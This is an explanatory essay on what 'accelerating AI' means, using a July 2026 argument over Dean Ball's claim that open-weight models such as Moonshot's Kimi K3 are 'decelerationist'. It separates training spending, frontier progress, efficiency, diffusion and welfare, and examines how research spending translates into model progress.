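# What "accelerating AI" means: spending on frontier training or the spread of existing capability

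## The July 2026 argument over open models

An accelerationist wants AI to advance faster, and a decelerationist wants it to slow down. People also use "decelerationist" to describe things that slow AI down, intentionally or not. In both terms, the speed of AI could mean the rate at which companies spend money to build more capable systems or the rate at which people and firms adopt existing ones. The same product can raise one rate and lower the other.

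This ambiguity led to a public argument in July 2026. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a strong AI model that it promised to let anyone download. The next day Dean W. Ball, who works on policy at ChatGPT's American developer, OpenAI, wrote on X that downloadable models like K3 are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment. Critics answered that putting capable AI into more hands is acceleration too. Readers need five terms to follow the argument, and K3 illustrates all of them.

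### The terms, with Kimi K3 as the example

A large language model, the kind of AI system in dispute, consists of numbers called parameters or weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable models at a given date. In July 2026 the two leading public models were Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI conceded in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trailed both overall. The outside testing firm Artificial Analysis also placed K3 behind both on its index, which combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives the scores at launch: 60 for Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 for K3. The next best downloadable model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51.

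A **training run** is the computation that produces a model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that the developer feeds in vast amounts of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights, until the system can predict and eventually generate humanlike content. The developer has to pay for this before the model earns any money. How much capability the money buys depends on method as well as scale. Moonshot estimated that K3's new design, data and training recipes together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2. An efficiency gain here means a fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

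**Inference** is the computation a finished model performs each time it answers a request. It proceeds in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts, which are blocks within the model. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, puts the portion used at 104 billion parameters, under 4 percent of the total. All the weights must still fit in the memory of the machines running the model, and Moonshot recommends connecting 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, to serve it.

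Unlike training, inference costs money every time a model is used, and the bill grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (less for text its servers had recently processed) and $15 per million output tokens. Those prices are a poor guide to what a job costs, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Running the Artificial Analysis index on K3 cost $0.95 per task, about the same as one of the two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04), and far less than the other, Fable 5 ($2.75). GLM-5.2 cost $0.47.

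**Capital expenditure**, or capex, is spending on lasting assets, which in AI mainly means data centres and the chips inside them. The same chips can train the next model or answer requests for the current one. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. American companies build on a much larger scale. In a June 2026 essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) excerpted, Ball wrote of data centres costing $100 billion each and argued that nobody builds them to serve a hundred approved customers. He argued that the investment assumes American firms can sell AI services to more or less the whole world.

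Anyone may download and run the weights of an **open-weight** model, subject to the developer's licence. A closed model's weights stay on its owner's servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. K3 became an open-weight model on 27 July, when Moonshot posted the full weights and a technical report on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Yicai news service). The files total 1.56 terabytes.

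That headline, like plenty of other coverage, calls K3 open source, but "open source" and "open weight" mean different things. Besides the weights, an open-source release should give outsiders enough code and information to study how the model was made, although standards groups still argue over how much. An open-weight release can leave the training data and the model's history undisclosed. K3's licence also limits commercial use. Under the clause quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), a business that sells access to models as a service, and whose group revenue passes $20 million in any twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

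Running a model with free weights still costs money, because someone has to own the accelerators. When Willison wrote, seven companies were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and most charged the same as Moonshot. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that this kind of outside hosting was a large part of why a company short of chips would publish its weights. It let Moonshot reach customers through computing capacity that other firms had already paid for.

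### How close K3 came

Chinese open-weight models already did a large share of routine work before K3 launched. In the week of the launch, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. None of them was as close to the frontier as K3. Observers usually express distance from the frontier in months, counting back to when the closed labs had an equally good model.

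Nathan Lambert, who formerly trained open models at the research institute Ai2, estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap had shrunk from a disputed 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5. He left open whether to call it the gap between open and closed models or between Chinese and American ones, because K3 narrowed both. He wrote within days of the announcement, before anyone outside Moonshot could download the model, and relied heavily on the release materials and early leaderboards.

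Others put K3 further back. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He noted that Moonshot had run its tests at maximum effort, and he expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks. Ball's impression from coding sessions was that K3 roughly matched the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which implies a gap of three and a half to six and a half months. A gap of four to five months fits all three estimates. Lambert's is the most favourable to K3, and there was not enough evidence that week to show which was right.

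### Ball's post of 17 July

Ball had been at OpenAI for less than two weeks. He had earlier been a senior adviser on AI in the White House's science and technology office, and had co-written the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He came to OpenAI from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gives 6 July as his starting date. He was hired to lead a new team, and in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) he described its work as shaping the company's policy on frontier AI and its internal governance.

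Ball's post of 17 July lists six observations about K3, the first two about the model and its country of origin. He thought K3 was very good, and too good to explain away as a product of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He doubted that it was cheap to run. He was surprised that the Chinese government still allowed companies to publish the weights of models this capable.

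Point 3 opens with the claim at issue, that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist", and Ball added that he was still surprised that so-called accelerationists are so excited about them. Most of the rest is about their motives. He suspected that they like open-weight models because governments cannot effectively control them, and he compared the strategy to that of the hill peoples in James Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed*, who kept themselves beyond the reach of states. Only the final sentence supports the word "decelerationist": "in the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex."

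Ball gave no other reason in point 3. He did not set out the steps, but the usual reconstruction is that a free rival of similar quality reduces what a closed lab can charge, which leaves the lab less money for its next model. He did not estimate how much investment open weights deter, or make clear whether he meant capex for training, inference or both.

Ball's fourth point is that one probable outcome of a world dominated by open-weight models is "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. He called this a dystopian hellscape. He recalled that when he worked in government, self-described accelerationists lobbied him to support a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that startups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away. They told him AI could not progress any other way. If they were right, private investors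 would not fund frontier models that are given away. This is the closest the post comes to evidence for point 3, but it is an anecdote about what some lobbyists believed, and they had an interest in the subsidy.

A large part of the response was about this fourth point, and Lambert thought the unexplained word "communism" caused much of the backlash. One of the remaining two points was a forecast that Washington would discourage the use of Chinese models by creating regulatory risk. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official responded to this forecast with a personal insult. The other point was a judgment that open-weight models of K3's ability make the world slightly more dangerous, though not noticeably so yet.

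### The clarification of 18 July

On X the next day, Ball withdrew the unqualified version of his claim. He still held that open weights slow capex "on the margin", and added that open-weight AI is accelerationist in many other ways.

"On the margin" is an economist's phrase for a change relative to what would otherwise have happened. Here it means that investors put in somewhat less than they would have without open-weight models, which can be true even if total investment rises every year. The earlier word, "inherently", suggested something much stronger, that a fixed property of open-weight models decides which side of the argument they belong on. The revised version describes one effect that slows investment, alongside other effects that speed AI up.

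Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, reported that Ball, when pressed during the debate, separated the speed of adoption from the speed of development, a distinction his first post lacks. He rated open models about as accelerating as closed ones for adoption, meaning how quickly capable AI reaches as many people as possible. But he considered them a significant brake on development, meaning how fast the best available capability rises. Chizhik's account is second-hand, and a "significant" brake is more than a slowing "on the margin", so it is better evidence of the distinction Ball had in mind than of the size of the effect. Mowshowitz, who defended Ball, also read the first post as a remark about the capabilities of the largest frontier models, and thought many of the people attacking it had missed this.

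In the clarification, Ball quoted his 2024 essays arguing that the United States needed to lead in open-source AI, stood by them, and recalled that in government he had helped develop ideas strongly supportive of open-weight models. He also wrote that frontier models were approaching, but had not reached, the point where publishing their weights would pose unacceptable national security risks. That concern is separate from the one about capex. It could justify restricting open weights even if they had no effect on investment, but it does not support the claim that open weights slow AI down.

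Ball's corrected claim was about capex, although the argument had started over a word about AI. If he is right, open-weight models keep capex somewhat lower than it would otherwise be. The missing investment might have paid for a larger training run or for more machines to answer requests. The same models also let people who could not or would not pay for a closed model use AI of nearly the same quality. The two posts don't settle whether slowing capex amounts to slowing AI, because the answer depends on what "faster" refers to.

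## Five things that "accelerating AI" can mean

Ball was writing about investment in AI, while most of his critics were thinking about its use. Several quantities link investment to benefits, and any of them can speed up while another slows down. Nearly everything the two sides said concerns five of these quantities.

**Spending on frontier training** is what companies pay each year to produce the most capable models. It includes researchers' salaries and the computation for training runs and the experiments that precede them. Capex, the term Ball uses, excludes salaries and includes machines used only to answer customers' requests.

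**Frontier progress** is improvement in what the best model can do. Researchers usually measure it by points on an index of test results or by the length of the tasks a model can finish.

An **efficiency gain** makes a fixed level of capability cheaper to train or run. A price cut can look the same to a customer, but a seller can also cut prices by accepting a smaller margin, without improving production. The natural unit for measuring efficiency is the cost of a finished task. Stout (2026) credits this point to the technology analyst Ben Thompson in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a reply to Ball on the blog Truth on the Market.

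**Diffusion** is the spread of an existing capability to more users, firms and tasks. These don't always increase together. For example, a company that gives all its staff a chatbot adds many users but perhaps only one task.

**Effects on output and welfare** are the extra goods, services, health and free time that people get from AI, minus the harm it does. In computer security, for example, Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model cannot protect billions of devices, while open models running locally may be the only economical way to detect phishing on that scale. A better frontier model would help little with that job until someone could afford to run it for all those devices.

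### Inputs and results

Spending is an input, and effects on output and welfare are the final result. Frontier progress, efficiency gains and diffusion come in between. Each results from earlier work and is an input to what people later do with AI.

Spending is a weak definition of acceleration, though it may turn out to be a useful early sign. If chips doubled in price, a lab would have to spend more to train the same model. If researchers found a way to train with half the computation, the best models could improve without any increase in spending. Anyone who measures the speed of AI in dollars assumes that a dollar buys a fairly steady amount of capability.

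Use also affects spending, because companies invest when they expect to sell something. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* summarises a cycle that the economist Carlota Perez found in earlier technologies. Technologists build on a little-noticed breakthrough for decades until it attracts wider adoption. Financial capital then takes over, a bubble forms and collapses, and society absorbs the technology afterwards. The investment boom follows adoption in this cycle, so faster adoption might bring investment sooner. The boom also comes just before a crash, so a peak in spending is a doubtful sign of lasting acceleration. AI may not follow the same cycle.

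Frontier progress can slow while capex stays the same. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and then move some of it away from research on new capabilities. In their illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computation, raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent, and also gives more to safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Meanwhile, the same data centres would serve far more customers, so the diffusion of AI would probably speed up even as frontier progress slowed.

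### Faster than what, and over what period

People who agree on a quantity can still disagree about whether it is accelerating. In arguments about AI, "accelerating" often just means moving fast, rather than gaining speed as it does in physics. If a frontier index stands at 10, 12 and 13 in successive years, it is still rising, but progress has slowed from two points a year to one.

The choice of scale can reverse that conclusion. Suppose each point on the index stands for a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can finish, with 10 points equal to 1,024 minutes. Then 12 points is 4,096 minutes and 13 points is 8,192. Task length grew by 3,072 minutes in the first interval and 4,096 in the second, so by this measure progress across the same three models sped up. Unlike spending and user counts, capability has no natural unit, so claims that the frontier is "accelerating" depend on the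 choice of units more than they appear to.

People also leave out what they are comparing with. "Slower" can mean slower than before, or slower than things would otherwise have been. Ball uses the second sense when clarifying that open weights slow capex "on the margin".

The same confusion arose in a debate that began in September 2026 over "pacing the frontier", the idea that labs should limit how fast they improve their best models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that labs must slow down, and added, "Progress will still seem fast." He believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. If he was right, a paced frontier could still move faster than it did in 2025.

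rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes Amodei's passage and objects that the labs went on to release models that beat their own earlier results. Those releases show that the frontier kept rising. They can't show whether it rose more slowly than it would have without any restraint, because nobody observes that other path. The poster's longer record is better evidence. The same chief executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023 and then, in the poster's judgment, did approximately nothing to slow down.

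What counts as "fast" or "slow" depends on how much someone expects from AI. Mowshowitz observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of pacing say they want AI to go fast, but that the future they describe, though extremely fast by historical standards, is "not all that fast". Someone who expects far more from AI could ask for a slowdown and still end up with faster progress than those opponents have in mind.

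The period over which speed is measured also matters. Rao (2026) makes a long-run argument in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, which is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The subtitle adapts a saying popular with soldiers and shooting instructors, who teach that a person who hurries fumbles and loses more time than the hurry saved.

An accelerationist who applies the saying to AI can support a lower speed this year for the sake of more progress over a decade. This reasoning works only if haste causes a setback. A serious accident might lead governments to halt training, or new models might arrive faster than firms can learn to use them. For example, a frontier that rises 20 points a year for two years and then stops for two years after an accident gains 40 points, while one that rises 12 points a year gains 48 over the same four years. Without the accident,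 the faster frontier would have gained 80. The case for pacing as a form of acceleration therefore depends on how likely such a setback is and how long it would last.

Others have linked speed and smoothness the opposite way. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists arguments people make against a slowdown, including that faster work on capabilities makes progress smoother. Another is that speeding up now might force later progress to be correspondingly slower, perhaps because a lab that has already raised its budget tenfold will struggle to do it again. Someone who accepts this argument could favour speeding up now in order to slow progress later.

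Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing the speed of development, going faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't. He adds that no one yet knows what this would mean in practice. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks pacing could also benefit the frontier labs commercially by giving them time to reduce the overhangs, or backlogs, that advancing models create.

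### The distinctions people drew in July

Ball distinguishes development from adoption, which correspond to frontier progress and diffusion. Capex, the quantity in his original post, is neither. It matters to his argument as a cause of development, so he needs to show both that open weights reduce investment and that the lost investment would have advanced the frontier. Efficiency gains don't fit neatly into either category, because developers produce them but most people notice them as cheaper access to existing capability.

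The X writer bayes used a different pair of terms, "scale-up" and "scale-out", which come from computing. Scaling up there means replacing a machine with a more powerful one, and scaling out means adding more machines. For AI, scaling up is building a more capable model, and scaling out is running existing capability in more places. This wording is fairer than Ball's because both terms describe growth and neither implies that the other side is slowing AI down. Even free models need accelerator chips to run on, so scaling out can increase capex for inference while spending on training falls.

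Chizhik reports that Neil Chilson, who formerly worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, objected that Ball's claim holds only if the speed of model development is all that counts. Chilson said the pace of real-world use and problem-solving should count too. Chizhik gives the examples of government agencies, mid-sized businesses, research institutions and countries without their own labs, none of which could afford a frontier contract.

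Chilson can accept every step of Ball's reasoning about investment and still reject the word "decelerationist", so the objection is hard to refute with economic data. But it is also incomplete, because "counts too" leaves the weight of wider use unspecified. If open weights slow frontier progress and speed up use, Chilson needs a way to weigh the two against each other before anyone can say whether AI as a whole has accelerated.

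Other critics disputed the facts. Krish Ray, a developer, argued that distributing capable AI broadly might be the most effective way to accelerate progress. The X user onusoz reposted Ball's text, commenting sarcastically that "nothing accelerates progress as much as crony capitalist cartels" and that nothing slows it like the open sharing of knowledge and science. If "progress" here includes progress at the frontier, these critics measure acceleration as Ball does but reject his conclusion. People who can inspect and modify a strong model may find improvements that its maker missed, and other labs can then use them. Neither critic estimated whether those improvements would make up for any lost investment.

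According to Chizhik, Ball conceded the short-term argument to his critics but kept his long-term argument about capital. Chizhik concluded that both sides were right on different timelines. That conclusion is too simple, because "short term" and "long term" don't correspond to adoption and development. Shared knowledge can keep improving models for years, and investment could begin to fall within months.

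Andreas Kirsch, a machine-learning researcher, said the meaning of "accelerate" was the crux. That is true of the dispute between Ball and Chilson, who could agree on all the facts and still disagree. It is less true of Ray and onusoz, who made claims about what causes progress. Much of the public row had little to do with either question. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) links to six posts under the heading "The Backlash". According to its summaries, the posts mock OpenAI's commercial motives, accuse it of wanting a kind of feudalism, or compare Ball to Steve Ballmer, the Microsoft chief who once called Linux a cancer. None of the summaries mentions what "accelerate" means.

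### Two invented worlds

Whether AI is accelerating can depend on the measure, as a made-up example shows. Last year, companies spent $100 billion on frontier training and the frontier index rose 10 points. In world A, they spend $200 billion this year, the index rises 20 points, and prices and the number of users stay the same. In world B, they spend $120 billion this year and the index rises 12 points. Producing last year's level of capability also becomes 90 percent cheaper, sellers pass the saving on, and the number of users doubles.

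| What is speeding up | World A | World B | Faster world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on frontier training | $200 billion | $120 billion | A |
| Frontier progress | 20 points | 12 points | A |
| Efficiency: cost of last year's capability | unchanged | down 90 percent | B |
| Diffusion: number of users | unchanged | doubled | B |
| Effects on output and welfare | depends on the value of better models | depends on the value to new users | undecided |

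In world B, every quantified measure is higher than in the previous year, including company spending and the rate of frontier progress. World B is "decelerationist" only compared with world A, and even then the label applies to open-weight models only if they caused the difference.

The last row needs more assumptions. Suppose last year's users got 100 units of benefit from AI, and each index point adds 5 percent to a user's benefit. World A's users now get 200 units, and world B's original users get 160. The new users in world B didn't think AI was worth the old price, so suppose they value it a quarter as much as the original users do. They add 40 units, which brings world B's total to 200 as well.

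Small changes in the assumptions break the tie. If the new users value AI half as much as the original ones, world B leads by 240 to 200. If instead each index point is worth 10 percent, world A leads by 300 to 275. The calculation also leaves out the $80 billion that world B didn't spend on training and the resources it saved through cheaper production, which both favour world B. The strongest case for world A is that the value of capability may rise in jumps. If a model 20 points better can design a new drug and one 12 points better can't, a steady 5 percent per point badly understates what the extra spending bought.

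Over a longer period, the ranking can change even for people who use only cheap AI. Suppose the frontier keeps rising by 20 points a year in world A and 12 in world B. Each level of capability becomes cheap after one year in world B but takes three in world A, where sellers with no free rivals keep prices high for longer. At the end of year five, cheap models are 48 points above the starting level in world B and 40 in world A. Both reach 60 in year six, and a year later world A leads by 80 to 72. Ball's long-run case follows this pattern, and it depends on the gap in progress lasting for years and on expensive capability eventually becoming cheap in world A as well.

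### What accelerationists had asked for

Whether Ball should have been surprised that accelerationists welcomed open-weight models depends on what they wanted to accelerate, and their texts differ considerably on this.

The word "accelerationism" is older than the AI boom and began as a criticism. *A Marxist heresy?*, an article in the journal Radical Philosophy, traces it to Benjamin Noys, who used it in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative* for a tendency he opposed. The British philosopher Nick Land, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, finds the idea already complete in *Anti-Oedipus*, a 1972 book in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari recommended that revolutionaries "accelerate the process" of the market instead of withdrawing from it.

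Land describes the process as a feedback loop between capital and technology, in which each round of growth feeds the next. In his account, the process has no purpose outside itself ("It grows in order to grow"), humanity is its temporary host, and human welfare is not one of its goals. Of the five quantities, this comes closest to spending and frontier progress, each driving the other. A reader who took the word from Land would have good reason to call anything that interrupts reinvestment decelerationist, and so would find Ball's usage natural.

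Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted the word for the left in their 2013 *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. They complained that the political imagination was paralysed and called on the left to recover its own suppressed accelerationist tendency. They thought capitalism held technology back, and that a different politics could free it and turn it to common ends. They also accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration, since a society can move very fast without changing direction. They praised the effect of technology on how people live, and more investment under existing ownership would not have satisfied them. Looking back in e-flux (2025), Noys asked whether accelerationism had disappeared or mutated. He thought its questions about technology might still be relevant, even if its way of raising them had not lasted.

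One offshoot was effective accelerationism (e/acc), which spread among technologists online from 2022. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, then writing as Beff Jezos, and a pseudonymous co-author wrote its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They described life and intelligence as processes that capture ever more energy, and wanted civilisation to grow along that path, with no special loyalty to biological humans. On this view, frontier progress and output on a cosmic scale are good, and the price of AI and the number of people using it hardly matter. If open weights slow frontier progress, someone who holds only this view should be uneasy about them, so Ball's surprise is reasonable here.

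But the movement's prominent figures soon went beyond the *Notes*. In later interviews Verdon defended open-source AI as a way to keep control of the technology from concentrating in a few hands. The investor Marc Andreessen was more explicit in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wanted big AI companies to be free to build as fast and aggressively as they could, and open-source AI to spread freely and compete with them. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he called for a feedback loop between intelligence and energy and treated falling prices as the measure of abundance. Across the two essays he praised frontier progress, efficiency gains, diffusion and welfare, and he assumed that these goals were compatible. Ball is entitled to challenge that assumption, but he had no reason to be surprised in 2026 by an enthusiasm that Andreessen had expressed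 in print in 2023.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative called d/acc in *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. The d stands for "defensive", "decentralised" or "differential". He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, and to avoid concentrating power. In a 2025 follow-up, he discussed an emergency measure that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He kept the word "acceleration" even while considering a near halt to frontier training. He wants to increase welfare and the spread of particular tools, so a fall in AI capital spending would not count against his programme.

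None of these writers treats spending on training as good in itself, although Land's self-feeding loop comes close. Ball's evidence suggests the same about accelerationists, many of whom, he wrote, don't regard making and serving frontier models as a legitimate business. Yet those who lobbied him for a federal data centre wanted both frontier training and free distribution, with public money replacing any private investment that free models drove away. Ball dislikes state-provided AI, but that is a separate objection from saying it would be slow.

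## How well spending tracks progress at the frontier

Ball's claim about capex is a claim about AI only if spending improves frontier models at a fairly dependable rate. Suppose investors spend 20 percent less than they otherwise would. Spending is a good proxy for frontier progress if the best models then improve 20 percent more slowly, but a poor one if they improve only 2 percent more slowly, in which case someone who cares about the frontier has little reason to care about capex. The evidence suggests something in between, with long and irregular delays between spending and results.

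### From a dollar of capex to a finished model

AI capex buys land, buildings, power and cooling equipment, and chips. The chips can't run until the rest is in place, so money a company commits this year may not be used to train a model until next year or later. The assets then last several years. A lab can therefore keep training larger models for some time after its investment stops growing.

The company that buys the chips may not be the one that trains on them. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, rents all the computing for its research and development from cloud companies. Z.ai, which listed the same month, appears to rent most of its computing. Both developers record the rented computing they use for training as an operating cost, and any capital spending appears in the cloud companies' accounts.

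Labs rarely disclose how they divide their working chips between customers and research. The economist Li Gan (2026) assumes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a lab at full speed puts half of its computing into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, which leaves 45 percent for customers. Larsen and Dean's illustration started from 64 percent for capability research. Neither figure is a measurement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists how labs divide their R&D budgets among staff, data, experiments and AI assistance as one of the biggest unknowns in the subject.

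Most research computing never goes into a model that outsiders can use. Before the final training run that produces a named model, a lab tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data with other models, and trains some models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated how much is left for final runs by combining an earlier estimate for OpenAI with figures that MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose when they went public.

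| Developer | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent | about $27 million |

The Chinese companies' R&D totals come from their filings, but the costs of their final runs are estimates. Denain and Wu divided the number of arithmetic operations in each run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied the result by the hourly rent. They assumed that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their rated speed in the main phase of training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations costs between about $3.6 million and $17 million. An outsider who knows only what a lab spent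 on a run can estimate how much computation it bought only to within a similarly wide range.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because it includes the company's Hailuo video models, whose training cost Epoch could estimate only loosely. Without them the share drops to 12.2 percent, close to the other two, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. All three figures are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably take up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

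Combining OpenAI's figure with Gan's assumption suggests that, roughly, 50 cents of each dollar spent on computing would go to capability research, including about 5 cents for the final runs of released models. The other 45 cents would fund experiments, which a lab uses to work out what to do in the final run. A lab whose budget shrinks by a tenth could therefore still afford the same final run this year by dropping experiments, but it would have a worse recipe for its next model.

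Companies can learn some of what their competitors' experiments revealed from publications, rumours or the behaviour of a released model. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but with only three companies and wide margins of error, the question remains open. If the prediction is right, research spending at the frontier also helps other companies advance, and those companies' budgets understate the research behind their models.

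### Equal spending, unequal progress

A model's capability depends on the amount of computation used to train it multiplied by how efficiently the lab uses that computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that by 2026 a lab needed 700 times less computation than in 2019 to match OpenAI's GPT-2 at predicting text. On average, efficiency therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year.

Moonshot estimates that K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. That gain took roughly a year, which matches this average, though Moonshot was judging its own work. If the estimate is right, the company could have matched K2 with 40 percent of the computation. A rival still using K2's methods would need to spend 2.5 times as much as Moonshot to train an equally good model, and the reason would not be visible in either company's budget.

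Efficiency accounts for only part of the progress. In an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that the computation used for pretraining grows four to five times a year. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Multiplying the midpoint, 4.5, by the 2.5-fold annual gain in efficiency gives an elevenfold annual increase in effective computation. On a logarithmic scale, more computation supplies about three fifths of that increase. This calculation is rough because the two estimates cover different models and years. It also overstates the contribution of spending, because chips improve and a dollar buys more computation each year.

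Progress also depends on which stage of training a lab spends its money on. Post-training follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch thought o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, with extra training that used less than a tenth of the computation of GPT-4o's pretraining. It judged that spending the same computation on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when it answers, which raises the cost of inference rather than training.

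The startup Magic makes an even larger claim in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It reports matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times less computation, for around half a million dollars. It also reports that a run costing about $4 million then beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. These are the company's own results, and they cover only pretraining and open models. They show that very different budgets can produce similar results, but not that $4 million is enough to train a frontier model.

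### Diminishing returns

A lab with more computing than it can use well will run less promising experiments, so each extra dollar should add less progress than the one before. In Gan's model, the pace of progress equals research productivity, which rises as AI gets better at helping, times the square root of the computation devoted to research. Quadrupling that computation doubles the pace, while cutting it by 20 percent slows the pace by about 11 percent (√0.8 ≈ 0.894).

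The delay can be smaller still. Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. That period lasts 18 months at full speed and 22.1 months if the share of computing that goes to research is halved. By the same formula, a permanent 20 percent cut stretches it to about 19.3 months. The delay is modest because, in the model, the lab's stock of computing doubles every six months however the lab uses it.

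That last assumption makes the model hard to apply to Ball's claim, because less capex would slow the growth of the computing stock. Suppose computing doubled every eight months instead of every six. By month 18 the labs would have 40 percent less of it, and the period would last almost 20 months. So even a large shortfall in investment adds only about two months in this model, mostly because the early gains in computing happen either way and the later ones come when AI is already doing much of the work.

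Gan assumed the exponent of 1/2 rather than estimating it from data, and the results depend on it. With an exponent of 1, there are no diminishing returns, and a 20 percent cut slows progress by 20 percent. With an exponent of 1/4, the same cut slows progress by about 5 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a different model, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D computation to the power 0.45. In this model, cutting computation alone by 20 percent slows progress by about 10 percent, much as in Gan's. But a lab short of money may also have to cut staff. Because the two exponents add up to 1, returns to labour and computation together are constant, so cutting each by 20 percent slows progress by 20 percent.

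AI now does some of the research labour, which complicates the link between spending and progress at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could accelerate without any growth in human staff or training computation, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If that happened, spending would no longer be a useful guide to progress at the frontier. By their rough calibration, it requires each additional point on Epoch's capability index to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimated that each point had raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, but noted that the figure had been rising.

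### OpenAI's loss record

Models like Gan's assume a link between computation and progress. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the lab's progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50 and 25 percent, the values are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here 2.8, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

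OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, one staff member says this code is a very good test because it has never been public, so a model can't have memorised it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

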